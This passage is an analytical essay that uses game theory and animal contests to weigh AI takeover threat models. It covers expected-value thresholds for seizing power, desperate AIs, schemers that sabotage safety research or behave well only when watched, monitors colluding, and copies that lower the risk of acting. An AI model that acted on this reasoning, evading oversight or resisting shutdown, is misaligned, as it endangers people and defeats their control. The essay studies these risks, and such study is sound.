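Shulman concluded that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An attempt is then less likely to succeed, and the AI is therefore less likely to make one.

The size of this double effect depends on how the AIs' thresholds vary. Suppose there are many AIs for which success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the value of the peaceful alternative, N, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among them. If each has an 80% chance of success, the 80% with an N below 0.8 will try, and 64% of all the AIs will succeed. If people halve the chance of success to 40%, only 40% will try and 16% will succeed, which is a quarter as many takeovers.

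But the share of AIs that try and fail rises from 16% to 24%, and failed attempts could still do enormous harm. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) points out that an AI with no chance of ruling the world might still be able to cause a catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage to human well-being worldwide with at least ten million deaths.

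Sotala also described how an AI might rationally try to seize power even if it would probably fail. Suppose two AIs could each, with enough preparation, gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and waiting only 0.02, a 5% chance of success is enough to justify acting now.

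In a scenario Sotala calls the wars of the desperate AIs, many developers build systems that are misaligned but not yet very capable. Many of these systems reason that a rival may be stronger and that their prospects will only get worse, so they turn on humanity even though they are unlikely to succeed. Some might want only enough independence to protect themselves from other AIs. People eventually contain the AIs, but only after they have done catastrophic damage.

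A low chance of successfully seizing power is therefore reassuring only if the AI's prospects are reasonably good when it remains peaceful. Sotala's AIs have poor prospects because of their rivals, but an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon could also have poor prospects.

### How the rule compares with an animal's choice

The same rule applies to the animals. In a fight to the death, N is the value of the animal's future, S is that future plus the prize, and F is zero. Like male fig wasps, Sotala's desperate AIs have little to gain by waiting.

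The rule also explains when a Hawk should back down in the Hawk-Dove game. If the prize adds 4 and an injury subtracts 10, S is 4, F is −10 and N is 0, so an animal facing a Hawk needs a 71% chance of winning to justify fighting. Two evenly matched Hawks each have a 50% chance and would do better to retreat. If the injury subtracts 3 instead, the threshold falls to 43%, and both should fight.

A golden-winged sunbird faces very little risk of losing when it chases off smaller birds, so its choice depends almost entirely on whether S is greater than N. It stops defending its flowers when nectar is plentiful elsewhere. A very powerful AI would be more like this sunbird than like a stag. Once it was nearly certain to win, the risk of failure would no longer restrain it, and only a good enough peaceful alternative or a strong enough inhibition would keep it from seizing power.

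Natural selection makes surviving offspring the measure of gain for animals, but an AI might value almost anything, including honesty or obedience. Its developers could therefore, in principle, change S and N by changing what it wants. They could also change its options, for example by making a takeover harder. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime in both ways, by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult.

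Selection also gradually removes inherited rules that do badly, whereas an AI that calculates would act on its own estimate of *p*, which might be wrong. Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the estimate is fairly accurate. An AI that required a 60% chance of success and estimated its chance at 70% would make the attempt even if its real chance was 10%, and there might have been no earlier generations whose failures corrected the error.

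The rule also treats an attempt as a single decision, but many animals decide repeatedly. *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games* models a conflict as a series of rounds. Each round has a downside, such as the energy spent on fighting, and a player's strategy is the probability that it will continue. Stags that roar at each other before fighting behave roughly this way.

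An AI could proceed in stages too. Carlsmith says his framework also applies to smaller steps, such as interfering with a shutdown or secretly copying itself to another computer. If the AI could abandon a step with little loss, F for that step would be close to N, and the threshold would be low. An AI that would never risk an open revolt might therefore still take some small steps towards one.

Finally, the rule assumes the other side's behaviour is fixed, but humans would adjust, just as the share of Hawks does in the Hawk-Dove game. They could punish failed attempts, reward cooperation or strengthen their defences, and each response would change an AI's expected payoffs. The threshold describes an AI's best choice at one moment and can't be used to predict where these adjustments would end.

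### Large prizes and cautious agents

A sunbird can gain only a few kilojoules by defending its flowers, but an AI that took over the world might gain vastly more than it could get peacefully. If failure is worth nothing, seizing power has the higher expected value when the chance of success is greater than N/S, the value of the peaceful alternative divided by the value of success. If success were worth a thousand times as much as the peaceful alternative, any chance above 0.1% would be enough.

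But having a thousand times the resources need not be a thousand times as good. Salamon imagined AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe provides enough material for the maximum, an AI would rather have that trillionth for certain than a 10% chance of the whole universe. It has no use for the rest, so it has no reason to gamble at any odds. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, the 10% chance is worth 100 billion times as much as the trillionth, and the AI would gamble at almost any odds.

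Shulman accordingly suggested building AIs whose demands people could meet with few resources, and making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between such AIs' payoffs from cooperation and from successful aggression. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Mallen, 2026) adds that unintended preferences of this sort become dangerous if developers leave an AI no better way to satisfy them than getting around its controls. In that case, N would be low only because nobody had made a small concession.

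Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out how small the concession could be. Suppose that an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in direct proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it peaceful. Forethought proposes training AIs to be risk-averse instead, so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. In its main example, the value of *w* dollars is

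u(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

On this scale $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and even the whole universe is worth no more than 1. The AI's attempt is therefore worth about 0.5. Suppose it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars. It should cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5,

which requires a payment of about $394. If it were 90% sure that people would pay, about $82 would be enough.

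This only works if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover. N can never be higher than the probability that people will pay, however much they promise. An AI that gave itself a 95% chance of winning, but saw only a 90% chance that people would pay, would refuse any sum. Forethought accepts that its proposal would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain to win, and sees it mainly as a way to make deals with earlier and weaker systems. But those systems would follow such a formula only approximately, since training doesn't give developers precise control over an AI's preferences.

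### The pull of absolute power

All these calculations use made-up values for S, F and N. To predict what an AI with unknown goals would do, we need a way to narrow those values down. A general ranking of positions by power won't narrow them because, as Tarsney proved, some agents mainly want protection from bad outcomes while others want a better chance of a few good ones.

The problem disappears in the extreme case of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose the outcome it likes best, so that power has the highest value on its scale, whatever its goals are. S can fall below this value only because of what the agent dislikes doing to gain power. Perfect certainty is probably unattainable, but the value declines smoothly, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty is almost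 as attractive.

Tarsney also considers an agent that must take a risk to gain power. Suppose a new position would expand what the agent can do in every direction, making it better able to pursue any goal it might have. If the agent prefers some outcomes to others, it would accept a small enough risk of a worse outcome to reach that position. How much risk it would accept depends on its goals.

Tarsney's easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents need very different chances of success before they would try to seize power. Each faces ten possible outcomes, which are equally likely if it keeps the peace. If it tries to take over, it gets its choice of outcome if it succeeds and the one it likes least if it fails. The easy-to-please agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, so peace is worth 0.9 to it and it needs a 90% chance of success. The hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and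 the other nine at 0, so it needs a 10% chance. Both would take absolute power if someone handed it to them, but with a 50% chance of success, only the hard-to-please agent would try to seize it.

Tarsney allows for this variation. He expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they can already expect something very desirable without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world with many competing powers, where even the strongest could not hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world usually carries large risks and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

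An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we should consider such a dislike no more likely than an equally strong liking. But developers do not choose goals at random. Carlsmith cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel's point that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, yet this is no reason to expect a particular car not to work. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives as reliably as engineers select an arrangement of parts.

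Tarsney thinks the most interesting next step is to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when it has a limited chance of success and failure would leave it much worse off. That would require good reasons for assuming a particular distribution of goals and losses. The uniform distribution of peaceful alternatives that made takeovers fall to a quarter is easy to calculate with, but nobody has shown that real AI systems would resemble it.

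## Which view the animal evidence favours

Biologists' findings suggest that animal aggression responds to payoffs. They count against the idea that animals have an urge to fight no matter how much it harms them, or that they hold back even when fighting would benefit them. But this helps defenders of instrumental convergence less than one might expect.

### Lorenz's theory of pressure

The best-known theory of an urge to fight comes from Konrad Lorenz, who published a popular book on aggression in 1963. He thought that animals, especially males, have an instinct to fight members of their own species. In his "hydraulic" model, the urge builds up like water behind a dam until something releases it. Small outbursts should therefore prevent large ones, and Lorenz believed that civilised people suffered from too few outlets for their aggression.

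In 1978 the biologist E. O. Wilson argued against the hydraulic model. He considered aggression one of the most changeable traits, and compared it to a mixture of chemicals that reacts only with a particular catalyst. The hydraulic model predicts that societies with combative sports will fight fewer wars, because the sports release pressure. Wilson sided with Richard Sipes, who held instead that combative sports and war rise and fall together. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen also rejected the hydraulic model, and Lorenz himself modified it in 1966.

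Lorenz described how attacks can evolve into harmless ceremonies, and he did not think that animals fight all the time. He thought aggression was useful because it spaced animals out so that their food would last, though Richard Dawkins later objected that this explained fighting by the good of the species. Danger can also override an urge, as when a thirsty antelope stays away from a waterhole with a lion beside it. So when animals avoid bad fights, we can rule out a blind drive that would push them into fights regardless of the harm, but we can't rule out an urge to fight.

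### Three hypotheses and two findings

One hypothesis is that animals fight out of a blind drive, which is the counterpart of the unconditional reading. A second is that fighting is a strategy that animals use when it pays and avoid when it doesn't, whether they judge this for themselves or follow an inherited rule. The third is restraint, meaning that animals hold back even when fighting would pay.

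The table compares how well the three hypotheses predict two findings from the animal studies. Each likelihood is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis were true. The values are invented for illustration.

| | Blind drive | Strategy | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fights stop as costs rise** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Killing happens when costs fall** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Both findings (product)** | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
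| **Probability after both findings** | 9% | 82% | 9% |

The last row assumes that the three hypotheses were equally probable at the start, so we divide each product by the total, 0.99. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that, under each hypothesis, the first finding doesn't change the probability of the second.

Optimists usually cite the first finding, for example that stags walk away from stronger rivals. On its own, this finding reduces the probability of a blind drive from 33% to about 5%, but it leaves strategy and restraint level at about 47% each, because a stag that never fought anyone would also walk away. To tell strategy from restraint, we have to look at what animals do when fighting becomes safe or when they have little to lose, as with chimpanzees that outnumber a lone neighbour and fig wasps with no future outside the fig.

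The second finding may be weaker evidence than the table suggests. There are millions of species, so biologists would probably have found a few killers even if restraint were the rule. If we raise the likelihood of the second finding under restraint from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of strategy falls to 69% and that of restraint rises to 23%. The chimpanzees are better evidence than the wasps in this respect, because the same males who avoid an even fight will kill when they outnumber their opponents.

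The starting probabilities matter too. Someone who began with 80% on restraint and 10% each on strategy and a blind drive would end up with 50% on strategy, 44% on restraint and 6% on a blind drive. That is a large change, but this person might still reasonably disagree with someone who began with equal odds on all three.

An optimist can accept the strategy hypothesis, and Brennan-Marquez more or less does, since he explains peace between species by the losses that conflict would bring. He and a defender of the conditional reading therefore make the same predictions about stags and wasps. We can divide the strategy hypothesis into two versions, one in which an advanced AI would gain by seizing power and one in which it would gain more by keeping the peace. The animal findings are equally likely under both, so if the two versions started out equally probable, each ends up at 41%. More observations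 of animals could raise both figures but would not make one version more probable than the other.

### Could the thesis be wrong?

A critic may object that the conditional reading passes this test too easily, because its defenders can say that fighting was advantageous whenever an animal fights and not advantageous whenever it retreats. A thesis that fits every possible outcome predicts nothing. The same objection applies to an optimist who attributes every case of peace to the losses a fight would have brought.

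Ben Garfinkel described a useful test case in his review of Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. His answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* describe a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and sometimes considers going to the gym but stays in. He plans and understands how the world works, yet shows no interest in ruling it. Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so we should ask what he would do if other kinds of power became that easy to get.

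The prediction in Carlsmith's reply could fail, because the couch potato might refuse to do jumping jacks for a billion dollars. It would become untestable only if Carlsmith explained the refusal by saying that the man must have disliked jumping jacks more than he wanted the money. To rule out such explanations, we have to measure the payoffs separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Gill and Wolf could do this with sunbirds by measuring energy. If the birds had defended their flowers most fiercely when defence wasted energy, the result would have counted against the strategy hypothesis.

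For AI, researchers would need to specify what counts as power, which goals they will test, what the agent can do, and what it believes about its chances before they look at the results. The choice of goals matters because if only agents that wanted unlimited resources sought power, the thesis would be false as Bostrom stated it, although a narrower version might still be true.

Imagine giving a hundred agents different tasks and letting each one take control of a shared computer. In some trials control would help with the task and carry little risk, and in others it would get in the way. The possible results would support different hypotheses:

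| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| More agents take control when it helps | The conditional reading |
| Agents take control just as often when it ruins their task | A blind drive |
| Agents refuse even when they know it would help and be safe | Restraint |
| Only agents with open-ended goals respond | A narrower version of the thesis |

A thesis also gains more support from a correct prediction when that prediction is definite. Suppose a vague version of the thesis is only that agents seek power when it suits them, so that when control becomes more useful, a rise, a fall and no change in power-seeking each have a probability of one-third. On a definite version, a rise has a probability of 0.9 and the other two results 0.05 each. Each observed rise would multiply the odds in favour of the definite version by 2.7, so three would favour it by about 20 to 1. A single finding of no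 change would favour the vague version by nearly 7 to 1.

Even a clear success in this experiment would fall well short of what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit, because taking over a shared computer would not show whether an agent would want to take over a country.

Garfinkel also questioned a more specific version of the thesis in Carlsmith's report, that an AI whose flawed objectives make it misbehave in some situations will also seek power in some situations. He imagined an AI trained with human feedback to avoid violence and stay out of fire exits. The trainers correct many kinds of violence, but the training building has only one fire exit. In a new building, the AI remains peaceful but sometimes walks through the fire exits, a form of misalignment that has nothing to do with power. Carlsmith agreed that the example was useful, and that a rule like "don't use the fire exits"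 seems less likely to lead to power-seeking than a goal of bringing about some outcome. If most flaws in real systems were like this one, this version of the thesis would be wrong, even if power remained useful for almost any goal.

### From natural selection to training

The 82% in the first table is for animals. Suppose there is a 50% chance that what made animals strategic also applies to AI, and that otherwise the animal evidence is irrelevant, leaving each hypothesis at one-third. The probability of strategy for AI would then be about 58%, with 21% for each of the others. How much to discount the evidence depends on what would take the place of natural selection for AI.

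Selection made animals sensitive to payoffs, but training may not do the same to AI. It is also unsafe to infer, as Zador and LeCun did, that AI has no survival instinct because it never evolved. Alexander Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, pointed out that something other than evolution might also produce one.

Garfinkel makes the strongest case that the difference matters. In his review for Open Philanthropy, he notes that human evolution often rewarded violence and control over others. If he remembers the high-end estimates of violent death correctly, people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. He also quotes the psychologist David Geary, who describes human evolution as mainly a struggle with other people over the resources needed to live and reproduce. AI systems face no such struggle during training. Their trainers would almost never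 reward an opportunistic killing, and could regularly reward an AI for giving up power, such as by letting someone switch it off.

Garfinkel concludes that human ambition is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. Evolution rewarded aggression directly, so we would expect people to seek power whether or not the thesis holds for AI. The same argument weakens the animal evidence both for and against the thesis. Selection favoured killing in fig wasps and restraint in stags facing stronger rivals, so these behaviours are little evidence of how a machine with a different history of rewards would act.

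He finds some reassurance in how people turned out. Our ancestors sometimes gained from violence and sometimes suffered retaliation or exile for it, and this mixed record was enough to make many people treat some acts as almost unthinkable. Most of us would refuse to kill an acquaintance with our bare hands, even to achieve something we cared about deeply. An AI that had received only negative feedback for violence might be even more reluctant. This is the restraint hypothesis with training as the cause, and the chimpanzees are not evidence against it because they had no such training.

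Garfinkel adds that an AI would have to change a great deal to go from a helpful assistant to a successful conqueror. If it changed gradually through trial and error, he argues, its early attempts at manipulation or violence would be clumsy, and people would notice and correct them.

Garfinkel acknowledges that planning may remove this protection. An AI that can predict the results of its actions could make its clumsy attempts in its own model of the world, where nobody would see them. Carlsmith replies that an AI could learn from experience how to plan, and then plan something that its trainers never rewarded. He worries most that people will reward good behaviour that comes from bad reasoning, such as an AI behaving well now to gain power later.

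A planner could go straight from harmless behaviour to a well-prepared attempt to seize power. Natural selection has no close parallel, because a species can't evolve through stages that do badly on the way to one that does well. Every ancestor of a fig wasp had to survive and reproduce. An AI's past restraint is therefore a less reliable guide to its future behaviour than an animal's, unless we know why the AI was holding back.

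The disagreement has a large effect on forecasts. Garfinkel and Carlsmith each estimated the chance that AI which avoids seeking power would be much harder to develop than AI which seeks it but still looks attractive to use, assuming that AI able to seize power was feasible and that there were strong incentives to build it. Garfinkel gave 15% and Carlsmith 40%. Together with their other answers, this led Garfinkel to a 0.4% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 and Carlsmith to about 5%. Garfinkel's figure is low partly because he gave only a 30% chance that AI able to seize power would be feasible by then. If we treat that as certain and keep his other answers, his estimate rises to about 1.4%.

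### Competition among AI systems

Competition between AI systems might reward aggression even if trainers never do. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which involves biology. Individuals must differ, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, since companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds.

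Hendrycks gives an example about the rules that companies set for their AI agents. A careful company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can break the law when doing so is useful and safe. Hendrycks expects such agents to do better on the whole, so that other companies adopt them or lose business.

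This hypothetical agent illustrates the strategy hypothesis. It has no urge to break the law, but it would do so if it stood to benefit. Hendrycks defines selfishness by what an agent does rather than what it intends, and draws a comparison with lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother will then mate again sooner. By one estimate, such killings account for a quarter of all cub deaths. A gene that made lions kind to every cub would soon become rare, whether or not lions understood why.

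Hendrycks also argues, in lecture slides with the same title, that the reasons animals cooperate would not protect us. Animals help relatives, with whom they share genes, but AI systems would have little comparable information in common with humans. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but we might have nothing useful to offer a sufficiently advanced AI. He rejects the idea that an instrumental incentive grows without limit, and concludes that an individual agent "will not necessarily shore up power". His prediction is about which agents become common, and it allows for many agents that never seek power.

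### Wolves, dogs and breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, but they point out that people have bred many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and have killed dogs that attacked humans or prevented those dogs from breeding. This selection has produced something close to the opposite of selfishness. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far people decide which AI systems to develop, release and replace, as OpenAI did when it developed GPT-5 to succeed GPT-4.

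Breeders change the payoff of aggression by changing how many offspring an aggressive dog can expect. Dogs are therefore consistent with the evidence from stags and wasps. They show that aggression can leave an animal with fewer offspring even when it is strong enough to win, if someone else decides which animals breed. Dogs are a better example for an optimist than jellyfish or plankton, because people deliberately control an animal that could harm them.

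Breeders can also select for dangerous traits. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs and say that an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Such systems would count as domesticated because people controlled their reproduction, but they would not be safe.

Another difficulty is that an AI might recognise which traits people are selecting for and pretend to have them. In an invented example, half the dogs in a population are aggressive, they pass this on to all their offspring, and breeders let them have only 20% as many offspring as gentle dogs. After three generations, fewer than 1% of the dogs are aggressive. But if 90% of the aggressive dogs in each generation behave perfectly whenever a breeder is watching, aggressive dogs have on average 92% as many offspring as gentle ones, and about 44% of the population is still aggressive after three generations.

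Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so the objection assumes what it is meant to prove. They add that natural selection could be responsible only if AI systems became a little more selfish in each generation and their designers never reacted. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument relies on selection, but it doesn't answer the argument from usefulness, which Boudry and Friederich set aside as outside the scope of their paper. An AI that wanted only to cure a disease could also have a reason to hide its plans if it expected its designers to disapprove and replace it.

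Boudry later took up that argument in an essay for Human Progress. He thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Animals have goals that persist across almost every situation, because staying alive nearly always helped their ancestors reproduce. A chess program also has a goal in a sense, but it never resists when someone switches it off one move before checkmate. Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and that people can change at any time.

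If developers could reliably do this, the AI would lose nothing by letting people switch it off, so it would have no reason to resist. This would be a good way to prevent power-seeking, and it is compatible with the conditional reading. But the behaviour of chess programs doesn't show that developers can do it, because those programs don't know that anyone can switch them off. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that systems built so far lack the persistent drives of animals and that language models only wait for instructions. Readers responded by pointing out that the attack on Hugging Face required no malice or evolved instinct.

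Hendrycks also disagrees with Boudry and Friederich about what markets select for. Hendrycks expects competition to reward companies that give their AI systems more freedom and weaker rules. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has made flying safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aeroplane and even its makers don't fully understand how it works. Passengers also know when a plane has crashed, whereas a customer whose AI quietly breaks the law and saves money may have no reason to complain.

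### When nobody controls the breeding

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become as selfish as he fears if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computers and money. People would then have lost control of the systems' reproduction, as they do when domestic animals go feral and choose their own mates. For this reason, Boudry wants to ban the release of self-replicating AI. Boudry and Friederich also note that an AI intelligent enough to escape might plan its own development instead of leaving it to blind selection, in which case neither dogs nor wolves would be a good guide to what it became.

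The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in 2026. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, they contrast breeder scenarios, in which people choose what to select for, with ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that nobody controls. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence, just as a virus can do great harm without being intelligent.

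They also objected to the comparison with dogs, arguing that people will increasingly have to judge complex AI systems by outward behaviour alone. Boudry answered that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but the dogs didn't understand the purpose of the breeder's test, and judging by behaviour works much better when the animal behaves the same way whether or not anyone is selecting it.

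A commenter on Carlsmith's work wrote that bacteria, plants and many other organisms tend to expand until they have used up all the available resources, unless predators or something else keeps them in check. If so, much of the peace in nature depends on the strength of an organism's opponents. The comparison with AI is limited, because bacteria expand by reproducing, which selection has always rewarded, and an AI might not want to copy itself. The comparison would apply better to the feral systems that Hendrycks and Boudry both worry about.

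Boudry mentions some more hopeful precedents. Parasites almost never wipe out the population they live on, viruses often become less lethal over time, and arms races between species rarely end with one side winning permanently. A parasite that killed every host would have nowhere to live, but an AI would have a similar reason to spare us only while it needed people, for instance to run its power stations.

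## What an attempt to seize power would cost an AI

Animals hold back from fights because they might lose, get hurt, or give up something better. An AI trying to seize power would face its own versions of these risks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), following the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, notes that for most final goals, trying to disempower humanity has expected downsides as well as benefits. Unlike an animal, an AI can run as thousands of copies, may face replacement within a year whatever it does, and depends on electricity that people supply. These differences could make the downsides restrain an AI much more or much less than they restrain an animal.

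### The chance of success

A stag facing a rival of his own size has roughly an even chance of losing. The AI runs almost no such risk in what Carlsmith calls the classic argument for AI takeover, which he finds in the work of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that this argument relies heavily on the AI being able to take over the world very easily and by many different routes. This is a somewhat stronger assumption than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, which only has to make world domination possible.

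If success is nearly certain, the AI can mostly ignore how bad failure would be. Suppose success is worth 1 and the best peaceful alternative 0.6. With a 99% chance of success, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −10 reduces the value of an attempt from 0.99 to 0.89, which is still above 0.6. With a 70% chance, the same change reduces it from 0.7 to −2.3. The AI's inhibitions also matter less if success is nearly certain, because it has many routes to choose from. An attempt can then be worthwhile even if the AI only slightly prefers ruling the world to its best peaceful alternative.

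Carlsmith considers a version of Bostrom's paperclip AI that needs only one paperclip. If trying to take over the world to check on the paperclip carried even a 1% risk of losing it, the attempt would look like a poor plan. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that the paperclip exists, it can gain at most a tenth of a percentage point of certainty, so it would need a chance of success above 99.9%.

Whether any AI will have such an easy path is uncertain. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But by then its developer would already have somewhat weaker AIs, which could have spent months repairing security holes and testing the systems that monitor it. Other companies' AIs would be improving too. Carlsmith is also unsure how much one superintelligence could do against many fast-running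 AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

### Rivals and accomplices

In a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 essay, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI trying to conquer the world by force would have to fight other AIs as well as people, because even AIs that cared nothing for humans would resist if its plans interfered with theirs. He expected any future war of conquest to be between mixed coalitions of humans and AIs, since he saw no strong motive for all the AIs to take the same side. In such a world, even a very capable AI would risk serious harm by attacking, as a stag does when it fights another stag, whereas a party of chimpanzees that finds a lone neighbour can attack at little risk.

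The protection works only as long as the other AIs oppose the attempt. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that no single AI will become dominant, but his hope depends on the work of other powerful AIs, which may also be misaligned. An AI assigned to monitor another might knowingly approve its misbehaviour. AIs could also rebel without any agreement. If one company's AI went rogue and people asked a second company's AI for help, the second AI might take the opportunity to stop obeying them too.

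Using several AIs adds less safety the more similar they are. If three AIs monitor a fourth, and each has an independent 10% chance of letting a takeover attempt through, the chance that all three do so is 0.1%, but it rises to 10% if the three are copies that always decide alike. Carlsmith thinks copies of one model will be very similar in how well aligned they are, and that some similarity probably extends to later generations and to AIs that other companies train with the same techniques.

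AIs that conspire also have to share what they win. If two AIs split the world evenly and each values its half at 0.5, neither should join when peace is worth 0.6, however likely the plot is to succeed. If peace is worth only 0.1, each should join when the chance of success is above 20%. They would also need a reason to prefer conspiring with each other to joining a coalition that includes humans. AIs that rebel separately avoid having to divide the winnings, but people may stop one before the next begins unless the AIs act at about the same time.

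### When there is little to lose

A failed attempt would probably end with the developers deleting the AI or retraining it to want something else. How much this deters the AI depends on what it expects if it makes no attempt. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the developers will soon replace the system, so its best peaceful alternative is worth only 0.1. Its success threshold is then (0.1 − 0)/(1 − 0), or 10%. A system with the same goals that expected a peaceful future worth 0.6 would need a 60% chance of success, because it would have much more to lose.

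Biologists know this situation from contests over territory. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the rule "escalate if owner, retreat if interloper" can be stable when an injury would reduce an animal's fitness more than winning the territory would raise it. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, objected that an animal's loss from a lost fight should be measured against what it would get by retreating. If only territory owners breed and vacant territories are rare, an interloper that always retreats will probably never breed, so fighting and dying is hardly worse for it than retreating. Grafen called this the desperado effect.

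Respect for owners can therefore undermine itself by giving intruders more reason to fight. When all animals respect owners, a territory is worth more because the winner will keep it for a long time, and an animal without one has less to lose. Suppose an owner can expect five offspring, an intruder that retreats can expect 0.1, and losing a fight means death. The intruder should fight whenever its chance of winning is above 2%. Where territories change hands often, winning one might be worth only four offspring, and an intruder that retreats might still expect two. It should then fight only if its chance of winning is above 50%.

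Grafen distinguished between losing now and losing for life. A rule that the older animal wins can be stable because the young can expect to win when they are old. If the larger adult wins instead, the smallest adults have no such prospect. An AI that expects its developers to trust it with more over time is roughly in the position of the young animal, while one that expects deletion at the next release is closer to the smallest adult.

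Grafen's argument is theoretical, and the evidence on why owners win is poor. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) found the experiments inconclusive, because they often could not separate an animal's motivation to fight from the outcome of the contest. The best-known test used speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. Grafen thought a convention might hold there, since the patches soon disappear and an intruder can find another. But according to *Game theory in biology*, later observers found that an owner who left briefly usually won his patch back from the newcomer after a contest in the air.

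Poor prospects lead to a fight only if the animal or AI also has some chance of winning. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a hypothetical misaligned AI, CoCo-Q, that wants to seize power in March 2028 but knows it is too weak. It finds several security holes in its data centre, but none leads to a plan promising enough to justify the risk of getting caught. It sabotages some safety research where nobody is likely to notice, and otherwise does as it is told. Nine months later its successor goes into use, and eventually AI takes over. Redwood Research calls an AI "early" if it has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. The system in the first example needs a 10% chance, so at those odds it would wait too.

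Waiting of this kind can look like good behaviour. Grafen suggested that an animal without a territory might test many owners, retreat from most of them, and fight only the weakest. An observer would see many peaceful retreats and one serious fight, although all were part of a single strategy. Similarly, a record of an AI declining bad opportunities to seize power is weak evidence about what it would do with a good one.

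It is also uncertain whether a system due for replacement has little to lose. If it expected its successor to share its goals and have a 50% chance of taking over, its peaceful alternative would be worth at least 0.5, and it would have a good reason to leave the attempt to the successor. Waiting would make the current system safer but its successor more dangerous. Redwood Research doubts that an early AI could count on its successor to pursue its goals. The AI might want things for itself, and developers could deliberately change the training data between generations so that any unintended goals differed.

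A reader of Carlsmith's 2024 essay guessed that a misaligned AI would value every peaceful alternative at close to zero, because its values would have almost nothing in common with ours. If so, most misaligned AIs would be desperados, and only a very low chance of success would restrain them. The guess assumes that there is nothing such an AI wants that people could identify and would reliably provide.

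### Injury and copies

A stag has one body, and an injury may end his breeding life, whereas an AI can run as many copies at once, so losing one might do little harm to its goal. Suppose a thousand copies share a goal, their peaceful work together is worth 0.6, and one copy considers an attempt to seize power that would be worth 1 if it succeeded. If people respond to a failure by shutting down only that copy, the other 999 continue working and failure is worth 0.5994. The attempt is then worth more than peaceful work if its chance of success exceeds 0.0006/0.4006, or about 0.15%. If people shut down all thousand, failure is worth 0 and the threshold rises to 60%.

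Developers would have good reason to shut down every copy, since a fault in one is probably in the others too. Animals rarely face this risk, because a stag's defeat does not lead anyone to remove every stag like him. But shutting down a widely used AI entirely would disrupt hospitals, banks and others that relied on it. If the AI expected people to hesitate for that reason, its threshold would be closer to the lower figure.

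Ants are a partial parallel to AI copies that share a goal. When a colony of *Aphaenogaster senilis* loses its queen, it raises a few replacements, all full sisters, and only one survives. The later-born queens don't fight the first-born, although the workers then kill them and they have almost no other chance to breed. *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* (Cronin and Monnin, 2010) tries to explain why. In one experiment, the later-born queens usually died without fighting even when the first-born had lost a mandible and could not bite effectively.

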